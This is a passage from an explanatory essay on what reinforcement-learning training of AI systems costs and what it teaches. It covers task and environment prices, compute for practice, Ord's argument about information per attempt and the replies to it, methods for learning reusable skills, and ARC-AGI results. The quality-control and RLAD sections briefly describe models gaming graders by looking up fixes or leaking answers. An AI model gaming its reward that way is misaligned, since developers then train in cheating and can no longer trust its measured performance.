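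Comparisons also go out of date, because they work best when they cover outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one. Meta collected its comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages for this reason, and a developer that starts a new model family needs new comparisons. Written example answers stay useful longer, because training a model to imitate them doesn't depend on what it currently writes. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used in a final model.

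Tasks written by experts cost far more each. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers, and several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare.

Much of this money pays for experienced professionals' time. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes one set of tests for which the data company Mercor assembled 256 bankers, consultants, lawyers and other professionals, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience. Each spent five to ten days constructing simulated firms, for a total of 1,280 to 2,560 working days. At an assumed $800 a day, the labour alone would cost about $1 million to $2 million.

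Suppose a robot teleoperator costs $30 an hour, the robot and its upkeep cost $20 an hour, and one recorded hour in four is good enough to use. A usable hour then costs $200. These figures are invented, but they show why robotics companies keep returning to simulation. Even at $50 an hour with every hour usable, the 13,000 years of practice behind OpenAI's cube policy would cost about $5.7 billion on real hardware. Developers would need fewer hours of good demonstrations, because each teaches much more than an hour of trial and error.

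### Building environments

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. At that price, two hundred would cost $4 million. The company pays once and reuses the copies for later models. It also uses records of old attempts in later training.

More complicated products cost more to copy. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of something like Slack, the workplace messaging service. Buyers can also pay to keep an environment from their competitors, and two founders independently said an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one.

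The environment cost per task falls when many tasks share one environment. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks. A $300,000 environment used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each, while a $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100. Coding environments often hold a single task, but they are relatively cheap to set up.

Software can also produce coding tasks with little human work. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project, SWE-rebench, that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It kept only changes that met several conditions, including that at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, or 4.7 percent. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. Buying that many from experts at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $4.9 million and $49 million.

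Later figures from 2026 are larger and less certain. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in May, repeats talk of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI paying over $10 million for single environments and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. An exclusive deal could raise the price of the Slack replica to about $1.5 million, so a $10 million environment would have to be much larger, such as an entire simulated company. Dagher wrote in September that laboratories spend billions a year on environments, but Dagher also wants the US government to stop sales of training data to Chinese developers, and the case for doing so is stronger if the data are valuable.

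In November, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate covers all types of labelling, and Forbes did not give a separate amount for environments.

### Compute for practice

An environment produces nothing until an agent practises in it, and the practice can cost more than the environment. An early example is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, mostly by playing against its current self. It used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ calculations per second for a day,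 so the total was

$$770 \times 10^{15} \times 86{,}400 \approx 6.7 \times 10^{22}$$

calculations. This is about a ninth of what Barnett and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. For all that practice, the agent could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

The game and the training code kept changing during those ten months. More than twenty times, the researchers moved the old network's weights into a modified network and continued training instead of starting again. They estimate that restarting after each major change would have stretched the project to 40 months. Afterwards, they trained a second agent from scratch using the final design. It won over 98 percent of its games against the original and took 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, about a fifth of what the researchers had used while working out the design.

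Simulated practice goes out of date even faster than human comparisons. In small-scale tests, learning slowed significantly when the training games were a few minutes old, and training on each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. A developer can keep an environment for years but has to generate new attempts in it for every model.

For language models, the best-known estimate of the cost comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume that a model attempts each task 64 times in a training run and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt. They price the tokens at $15 per million, which is what xAI then charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model:

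$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total cost is $2,400. This depends heavily on the length of the attempts. The figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt was a forecast for about a year ahead, and attempts reportedly averaged about 100,000 tokens when it was made. At that length, the cost is $96 per run, or $480 for five.

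Erdil and colleagues conclude that laboratories should pay a few thousand dollars for each task, because a poor task wastes compute. They sell environments at Mechanize, so they gain if laboratories agree. Their price also includes profit, so a laboratory may be able to make its own tasks for less. Whether a laboratory should spend as much on a task as on the compute depends on how much better an expensive task is, and automatically generated environments like CodeGym can be good enough to improve a model's performance outside those environments.

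Other guesses are much further apart. A discussion on Redwood Research's blog includes an estimate of $10 to $1,000 of compute for a hard software task, and a reply that this is 10 to 100 times too low. Even so, compute is clearly the largest item in a big laboratory's budget. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026.

### Quality control

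Money spent on a training task is wasted if the task is broken. A simulated website may have bugs, or a contractor may have secretly used a language model to write the task. The grader may also reward cheating. Buyers worry, for example, that an agent asked to fix a bug will look up the fix in a later version of the same code. Task builders therefore run models on each task and repair the grader over many rounds. If no model has solved a task, they may ask a second expert to try it without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible.

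Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to succeed in at least 2 to 3 percent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. At the other end, a developer might retire a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. Even when a model succeeds 2 percent of the time, a group of 64 attempts contains no success in

$$0.98^{64} \approx 27\%$$

of cases, and those attempts teach it nothing. With Erdil and colleagues' $480 per group, about $130 of the average spending buys no learning. For an impossible task, all of it is lost.

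Checking tasks can save more money than it costs. In a hypothetical example, a developer buys 1,000 tasks, 100 of which are impossible. At $2,400 of compute each, those 100 would waste $240,000, while checking all 1,000 at $100 each would cost $100,000.

A faulty grader can harm the model as well as waste money, because the model learns whatever the grader rewards. Dagher quotes Auriel Wright, formerly a reinforcement-learning researcher at Google, as saying that broken environments "will make our models worse", and the developer may have to discard the training run. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work as the number of tasks grows. Language models now do part of the checking, which also costs money. According to Dagher, Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on tokens than on its employees.

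### How much one result can teach

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that practice on long tasks is expensive for a more basic reason: each attempt provides very little information. The paper measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

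In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text and then learns what the token was. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. A model that has already learned a lot can guess most of the next token from the text before it, so late in pretraining each one supplies only about 3 bits. A pass-or-fail task supplies at most 1 bit, and only after the whole attempt. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for the reasoning problems of early 2025 and a million for the longest agent tasks of the time. The ratios of information per token are then

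$$\frac{3}{1/10{,}000} = 30{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3}{1/1{,}000{,}000} = 3{,}000{,}000.$$

These ratios are for the best case, in which the model passes half the time. If it passes with probability $p$, the average information in a result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At a 2 percent success rate, this comes to $0.113 + 0.029 = 0.14$ bits. A success provides a lot of information but happens only once in 50 attempts on average, while a failure provides almost none because it was nearly certain.

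| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Pretraining's advantage, 10,000-token attempts | Pretraining's advantage, million-token attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 | about 210,000 times | about 21 million times |
| 50% | 1.00 | 30,000 times | 3 million times |
| 70% | 0.88 | about 34,000 times | about 3.4 million times |

Erdil and colleagues estimate that each attempt costs $7.50. An attempt yields at most one bit of information, so a bit costs at least $7.50. At a 2 percent success rate, a bit costs about $53.

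Ord also suspects that models trained mainly by reinforcement learning will keep their depth but lose the breadth that comes from pretraining, and will have fewer abilities that surprise their developers. Reinforcement learning has often produced great depth in one subject. DeepMind's Go program was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses, and training its Atari programs on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, from Ming dynasty politics to fan fiction, so a better score on one test tended to mean that a model had improved in many other areas.

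This does not follow from the arithmetic, because a single bit could, in principle, strengthen a very general habit, such as checking one's work. Reasoning models show mostly small gains outside their training subjects. That is compatible with the hypothesis, but the gains would also be small if developers had trained on too few kinds of problem.

A chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model shows that using 100 times more computing to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, Ord calculates in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A rougher estimate is that matching the benefit of 100 times more pretraining would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

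Developers could accept poor returns from scaling up reinforcement learning while it used little computing. If it uses 1 percent as much computing as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9 percent. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point in July 2025 and that other companies were close, so gains that needed little extra computing would soon end.

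### Replies to Ord

Partial credit, which Ord discusses, can get more information out of an attempt. If a grader marks a task from 0 to 10 and every mark is equally likely, each result carries $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits. For a million-token attempt, this reduces pretraining's advantage from 3 million to about 870,000, which is still very large. Partial credit helps more with the problem of rare success, because a model that never finishes a task can still learn which attempts came closest.

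A stronger reply is that bits differ in value. Ord concedes that the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this point to explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, far too quickly if the number of bits were what mattered. According to the essay, nearly all of pretraining's bits concern something other than the task. When a model imitates a successful hotel booking, it mostly learns how that transcript was worded. A pass-or-fail mark contains only one bit, but that bit is about whether the booking worked.

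This explains why imitating a model's own successful attempts tends to work less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation supplies far more information. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw the same result in their puzzles. The single bit may still be a very noisy signal, according to the essay.

The essay agrees with Ord that the gains are narrow. It also accepts that a few bits can't teach a language from scratch, so they work only when pretraining has already brought the model close to the skill. But it argues that the gains are narrow because reinforcement learning improves only what the developer chose to reward, whereas pretraining seems to generalise because ordinary text contains an immense variety of small tasks. If that is right, a developer could broaden the gains by paying for more varied tasks. Variety will help less if the cause is scarce information, as Ord believes,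 and long tasks will remain a poor way to teach general skills.

A mathematical objection applies to the link between scarce information and poor scaling. Suppose that a model's score rises with the logarithm of the computing $C$ used in training, and that reinforcement learning always needs $k$ times as much as pretraining for the same result. Its score is then

$$a + b\log_{10}\frac{C}{k} = (a - b\log_{10}k) + b\log_{10}C.$$

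With $b = 10$ and $k = 10{,}000$, the score is 40 points lower at any given amount of computing, but each tenfold increase in computing still adds 10 points. A constant inefficiency lowers the curve without flattening it, so it can't explain why the returns to extra training are smaller.

Ord has accepted that an inefficiency that grows during training could flatten the curve, and longer attempts would have that effect. DeepSeek-R1's answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training. If length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total computing rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the computing allows only ten times as many steps. That would halve the slope. Ord's comparison with pretraining implies a slope about a third as steep, so longer attempts could account for part of the difference.

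Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) disputes how much the measured slope shows, partly because the slope comes from a few points on charts whose scales OpenAI had removed. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version of Ord's argument, had already partly answered this objection in November 2025 with a labelled version of the o1 chart, which confirms the factor of 100. Epoch AI's other objection is harder to answer. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. The slope therefore depends on the method and the tasks, and both have improved since o1.

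Epoch AI also notes that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time. Scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

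Practice consists mostly of the model writing attempts, so the same savings should make training on a task of fixed difficulty cheaper. Developers may not spend less overall, because they keep moving to longer tasks. Cheaper tokens also don't change how many bits of information each attempt provides.

Models have improved greatly since Ord predicted an end to cheap gains, as the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 show. Nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether Ord's slope was wrong or the developers spent more to get these gains, because outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning went into those systems.

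### How transfer changes the price

One vendor, Mercor, has published enough to estimate what an improvement costs. EconoTimes reports that its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a large Qwen model, whose success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. At Barber and Denain's prices, the tasks would have cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million, or roughly $34,000 to $345,000 per percentage point, excluding compute. Whether that is good value depends on how much the model also improved at other work.

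Suppose a developer wants an agent to handle returns at an online shop. A copy of the shop costs $20,000, and 100 expert-written tasks at $500 each cost $50,000. Compute costs $2,400 per task, or $240,000, and quality control costs $40,000, bringing the total to $350,000. The developer then spends $5,000 testing the agent on each kind of work before relying on it for that work.

In the worst case, the agent learns only to handle returns. In the best case, it also becomes reliable at nine other kinds of work, such as changing bookings and correcting invoices. In the middle case, it gets better at those nine, but each needs another $70,000 of training.

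| What the training achieves | Total cost | Usable skills | Cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns only | $355,000 | 1 | $355,000 |
| Returns, and a head start on nine others | $1,030,000 | 10 | $103,000 |
| All ten | $400,000 | 10 | $40,000 |

Even the head start cuts the cost per skill by 71 percent, but damage to an old skill raises it. If learning to handle returns impairs the agent's ability to search a catalogue, and repairing it costs $100,000, the one new skill costs $455,000 in total.

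Transfer can also justify a much more expensive environment. Replacing the $20,000 shop with a $300,000 one raises the cost of training from $350,000 to $630,000. If the agent becomes reliable at two kinds of work, the total with testing is $640,000, or $320,000 per skill, compared with $355,000 for one skill using the cheaper shop. If it becomes reliable at only one, that skill costs $635,000.

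## Systems that learn reusable parts

When a system can apply a skill to several kinds of work, the effort of training it is spread over more uses. In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a system on some tasks and only afterwards checked what carried over. Other methods specifically train a system to learn parts it can reuse in many tasks, such as a routine for moving a robot, a function in a program or a piece of written advice.

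### Options

In reinforcement learning, a reusable routine is called an option. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the idea in 1999, and defined an option by three things:

$$\text{option} = (I, \pi, \beta)$$

Here $I$ is the set of states in which the option can start, $\pi$ is the policy it follows, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it stops in state $s$. For example, a robot's option for opening a door could start whenever a closed door is within reach. Its policy would be to grip the handle, turn it and push. The option would stop once the door was open or turned out to be locked.

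A higher-level policy can then choose an option as if it were a single action. To fetch a cup from the next room, the robot might choose three options in turn: open the door, walk through and pick up the cup. A policy that commands the motors 50 times a second would make 1,000 decisions in 20 seconds, and a reward at the end would give little indication of which mattered. The robot could also reuse the door option when fetching a book.

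Designers can write options by hand, but it has been hard to get a system to discover useful ones. The reward for fetching the cup doesn't show where to divide the job, because the robot would earn the same reward with one long option for the whole job or a separate option for every motor command. Only other tasks can show which division is better, so the learner needs varied tasks and some reason to prefer parts that the tasks share. Each new option also adds a choice at every step, so many rarely useful options can slow learning.

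### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that looks for shared parts in computer programs. Each task consists of a few examples, such as lists of numbers paired with their sorted versions, and the system has to find a program that fits them. It repeats a cycle of three phases.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve its training tasks. In the abstraction phase, it looks for fragments that the successful programs share and adds them to a library as new functions. In the dreaming phase, it generates tasks by running random programs built from the library, solves them, and trains a neural network on these solutions and earlier ones. The network learns to predict which functions are likely to be useful for a task, and its predictions guide the search in the next wake phase.

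Shared fragments are often hard to see. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number can look quite different when written in basic operations. DreamCoder rewrites both in equivalent forms until a common piece appears. Programmers call this piece "map", a function that does something to each item in a list. This example had about $10^{14}$ possible rewritings, so the researchers devised a compact way to represent them all and search them in minutes.

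Roughly speaking, DreamCoder keeps a fragment in its library if doing so makes the library and the programs shorter in total. For example, an eight-symbol fragment that appears in five programs takes up 40 symbols. Storing it once and calling it five times by a one-symbol name takes 13. If only one program used the fragment, storing it would raise the total from eight symbols to nine. Unlike the reward for fetching a cup, this rule favors shared parts.

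A good library makes the search much smaller. If a program has six steps and each can be any of 10 basic operations, there are $10^6$ possible programs. If the library gains a function that replaces four of those steps, the program needs only three steps, each chosen from 11 possibilities, so there are $11^3 = 1{,}331$ possible programs.

| Operations available | Choices at each step | Steps needed | Programs to search |
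|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operations only | 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| With one useful function added | 11 | 3 | 1,331 |
| With one useless function added | 11 | 6 | 1,771,561 |
| With the useful function, and a network that narrows the choice to four | 4 | 3 | 64 |

The useful function makes the search about 750 times smaller, while the useless one makes it 77 percent larger. DreamCoder also trains a network because a growing library would otherwise give the search too many choices, as the last row shows.

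On list problems, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then built on that to find the largest number, then the $n$th largest, and finally to sort. Its sorting program uses five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. Written with only the original operations, the same program takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute-force search would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

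After training on 128 text-editing tasks, DreamCoder attempted 108 unseen problems from a 2017 programming competition, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." It solved 79.6 percent of them within ten minutes each, compared with 3.7 percent before training. With the competition's longer time limit, it solved 84.3 percent, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4 percent. It also solved nearly all the held-out tasks in drawing pictures and building towers from blocks, while versions lacking either the library or the network never exceeded 60 percent.

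DreamCoder also learned 93 percent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It first built functions for working with vectors, then a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both gravity and electric force. The orbit model failed to learn this kind of reusable law, but DreamCoder had an easier problem because it received numerical examples of each equation, whereas the orbit model had to infer forces and masses from positions. The 93 percent also refers to laws in the training set.

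DreamCoder learned separate libraries of functions for lists, text and towers, so what it learned transferred only between tasks in the same domain. When it started with only a few basic operations from a 1959 programming language, it took about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises. All of these tasks have short, exact solutions. Ellis and colleagues name noisy data as a key challenge, and expect common sense and ordinary language to require much more innovation.

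### Hints written for another model

Language models can use reusable parts written in ordinary language, and these parts can help even when they are vaguer than a program. *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model to write short hints for mathematics problems and another, with 1.7 billion parameters, to solve the problems using those hints.

One problem is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The hint is to describe each divisor by its exponents, with a different number as the example. Since $2025 = 3^4 \times 5^2$, every divisor has the form $3^a \times 5^b$. To have that least common multiple, the set must include at least one divisor with $a = 4$ and at least one with $b = 2$.

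The rest is ordinary counting. There are 15 divisors, which form $2^{15}$ sets. Twelve divisors have $a$ below 4, ten have $b$ below 2, and eight have both, so the number of suitable sets is

$$2^{15} - 2^{12} - 2^{10} + 2^{8} = 27{,}904.$$

Dividing by $2^{15}$ gives a probability of 109/128. The hint doesn't contain this answer, but it turns an unfamiliar question into a familiar one.

During training, a hint scored well if the solver often succeeded with it. The hint writer could have exploited this by giving away the answer, so the researchers told it not to and had another model check. To keep the solver from ignoring the hints, the researchers gave it a reward of zero on every attempt without a hint.

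The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning when both are trained on the same problems. The scores are percentages on test problems outside the training set.

| Test | Ordinary training, no hints | Hint training, no hints | Hint training, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 competition | 37.92 | 38.04 | 42.45 |
| Hard problems held out from the training collection | 21.67 | 23.54 | 24.84 |
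| AMC 2023 competition | 86.41 | 87.25 | 88.35 |

The gains are modest but consistent. The hints also raised the accuracy of a much stronger solver, OpenAI's o4-mini, from 80.38 to 85.83 percent. On AIME 2025, making 16 attempts with each of 16 hints solved 71 percent of problems, while making 256 attempts without hints solved 65 percent. Trying different approaches was therefore more useful than making the same number of attempts in the usual way.

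Part of this advantage may come from o4-mini, which wrote the hint writer's first training examples. The ordinary training had no such help. The method also writes new hints for every problem instead of building a library, so what carries over to new problems is the ability to write and use hints. The solver had to learn to use them. Before training, hints lowered its AMC score from 86.41 to 78.01 percent.

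### Practice for missing skills

A developer can also look for skills that many tasks share by studying where an agent goes wrong. In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare an agent's successful and failed attempts and list the skills the agent lacked. In one customer-service task, a customer wanted a refund to the credit card used for the order. The agent looked up the right order but sent the money to a gift card.

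The method keeps a skill only if the agent lacked it in at least 10 percent of failed attempts and got it wrong at least 20 percentage points more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. The second condition excludes mistakes that are common but don't affect the result. In customer service, four skills remained: reading structured records, giving tools the right details, finishing every part of a request, and checking that the company's rules allow an action.

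For each skill, a language model then writes a practice environment with its own automatic checks. A program generates new customers and orders for every task, so the agent can't memorise them. Success depends mainly on that one skill, so a failure is more informative than one in a long task, where many things could have gone wrong.

The agent learns each skill in a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the unchanged model. A small network learns which adapter to use for each piece of text. The table compares this with other ways of improving the same 30-billion-parameter model.

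| Method | Customer-service tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the original environment | 37.8% |
| Descriptions of the missing skills in the prompt | 39.6% |
| One adapter trained on all four skills | 40.9% |
| Four adapters, with a network to choose between them | 48.2% |

Separate adapters may help by preventing practice in one skill from overwriting another, as happened to shopping during Sokoban training. But four adapters have four times as many trainable weights as one, which could explain some of the difference.

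The customer-service result is weak evidence of transfer to unseen tasks, because TRACE chose the four skills by studying failures on the same benchmark. In a stricter test on software engineering, TRACE used one collection of programming tasks to find and train the missing skills, then tested the agent on 500 real software problems from another. The agent's success rate rose from 26 to 41 percent.

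Kang and colleagues also tested the customer service agent, without further training, on ToolSandBox, where an agent has to operate tools such as a device's wifi settings. Its partial-credit score rose from 0.411 to 0.482, about half the gain from training on ToolSandBox itself, which raised the score to 0.552. But the number of tasks completed with a perfect score rose only from 19 to 20 out of 129.

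### Pólya's problem-solving methods

In *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Pólya recommended general approaches to hard problems, such as working backwards from the goal or splitting a problem into simpler ones. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a 3-billion-parameter model could learn from such advice.

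The researchers gave the model about 7,000 school mathematics questions and asked it to solve each one using up to 64 different approaches. It wrote 128 solutions for each approach to each question. A program discarded those with wrong answers, and a reward model picked the remaining solution that best followed the approach. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the selected solutions and then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Like the ethical reasoning used to train Claude, these examples show a general way of reaching an answer as well as the answer.

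The main benefit was a wider range of solutions. On six harder mathematics benchmarks, the original model solved an average of 46.3 percent of problems at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning alone lowered this to 44.2 percent, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had observed. When the model learned 16 approaches before reinforcement learning, it solved 48.1 percent.

Variety in solutions also mattered more than the number of questions. With the same number of training examples, 463 questions each solved in 16 ways gave results about 7 percent better, in relative terms, than 7,408 questions each solved once. But models trained on varied approaches that led to wrong answers did worse than models trained only with reinforcement learning.

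RRV and colleagues tested transfer outside mathematics with MuSR, a set of questions about long stories. None of the models had trained on it.

| Type of question | Original model | Reinforcement learning only | 64 approaches, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who committed a murder | 50.50% | 53.15% | 57.36% |
| Where a character would look for an object | 45.25% | 46.23% | 45.98% |
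| How to assign people to jobs | 25.70% | 23.46% | 38.57% |

The largest gain, on the questions about jobs, is less impressive than it looks because the original model scored below chance. Guessing among the three choices would score about 33 percent, and the original model may have done worse because it often failed to give a usable answer. The murder mysteries have two suspects, so the trained model's 57 percent is a real but small improvement on the 50 percent expected from guessing. Programming scores rose from 51.14 to 52.82 percent, but those models had also done reinforcement learning on programming problems.

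The researchers had another model identify the approaches in solutions to 30 competition problems. Before reinforcement learning, seven solutions combined more than one approach, and afterwards 17 did. This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have, though the sample is small.

### Files that agents write for themselves

An agent can also keep reusable parts in files outside its weights. A skill file contains instructions or code for one kind of task, and the agent reads it when it gets such a task. A file on handling returns might list the checks to make before a refund and include a script for finding the original payment method. People can read and correct these files, and adding one doesn't damage the others. But the agent has to recognise when a file applies, and a mistake in a file can affect every later task that uses it.

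*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that writes such files while playing ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that come without instructions. Each agent tries a few actions at a time to test its ideas about the rules, then records the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts worth keeping. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the files preserve what the agent has learned when earlier parts of the game no longer fit. AdA also carried information from one try to the next, but in a network's memory, which people can't easily read or edit.

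The system scored 75.56 percent on a public leaderboard. It never trained its weights on the test games, so it had to learn their rules as it played. Frieder attributes the score to many design choices working together, so the score doesn't show how much the files contributed.

Larger models write more elaborate files. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes how the model played a maze game with guards when it could write and run code. It wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened. Together, the programs formed a small library for one game, much like DreamCoder's library for one domain.

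There is good evidence that keeping earlier work helps within a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the benchmark's standard software. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning and a condensed record of long conversations. These experiments tested reuse only on later levels of the same game. Showing that files from one game help in another would be stronger evidence of abstraction.

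### ARC-AGI as a test of abstraction

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are. By this definition, the robot hand that needed 13,000 years of practice to turn a Rubik's Cube would score badly however well it turned the cube.

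The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas that people learn early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. In an invented example, every grid contains two shapes and the change removes one of them.

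| Grid | Left-hand shape | Right-hand shape | Shape that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Blue, 4 squares | Red, 2 squares | Blue |
| Example 2 | Red, 5 squares | Blue, 3 squares | Red |
| Example 3 | Blue, 2 squares | Red, 6 squares | Red |
| Test | Green, 3 squares | Yellow, 5 squares | ? |

The first example fits "keep the blue shape", "keep the left-hand shape" and "keep the larger shape". The second example rules out the blue shape, and the third rules out the left-hand one. Of the three rules, only "keep the larger shape" fits all the examples, so the answer is yellow. A good puzzle includes examples that separate the likely rules, whereas CoinRun's training levels never separated the coin from the right-hand wall. The solver still has to think of the "larger" rule. A rule about blue or red would be useless because the test uses new colours.

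Scores on these puzzles have risen very quickly. The table shows ARC-AGI-2 scores and the cost per puzzle. The first row comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, and the next two come from an analysis by ARC Prize.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competition entry | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
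| Gemini 3 Pro with added software from the company Poetiq | December 2025 | 54% | $30 |
| Frieder's system | December 2026 | 87.22% | about $0.16 |

The last cost is an estimate that excludes training the model. The system had four graphics processors for up to 12 hours, or 48 processor-hours. At an assumed 80 cents per processor-hour, this comes to $38.40, or 16 cents for each of 240 puzzles. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little, but scores clearly improved at a similar price.

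The largest general models do even better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25 percent in the 2026 competition, whose entries had to run on limited hardware.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. The best systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 had reached 100 percent. For that result, the model ran on software that preserves its reasoning between moves. Faisal reports a score of 70.3 percent with the standard software, which preserves only the notes the model writes.

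The games cost much more to run than the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent at a cost of $18,817 for the whole set of games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Frieder's system scored 75.56 percent in nine hours on one graphics processor, which would cost $18 at an assumed $2 an hour, though it may have played different games.

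ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions, a measure closer to Chollet's definition than a simple success rate. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 percent of levels, and on average it used about half as many. Its notes were a compact shorthand for each game's objects and rules. One short line recorded the turn, the player's position, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing.

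This is strong evidence that a model can form useful abstractions in an unfamiliar game. It doesn't settle how intelligent the model is by Chollet's definition, because the score includes practice within the game but not what the model learned beforehand. GPT-6 Astra had far more text and training to draw on than any human player. ARC Prize does not call the result human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

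Smaller models can do well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and still do poorly in the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small at 81.7 and 2.55 percent. Players of the games have to find by experiment the kind of examples that the puzzles supply. Differences in how the models store earlier reasoning may also explain part of the gap.

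ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, since the current versions mostly require them to find and apply a rule.

### Built-in structure or more computing

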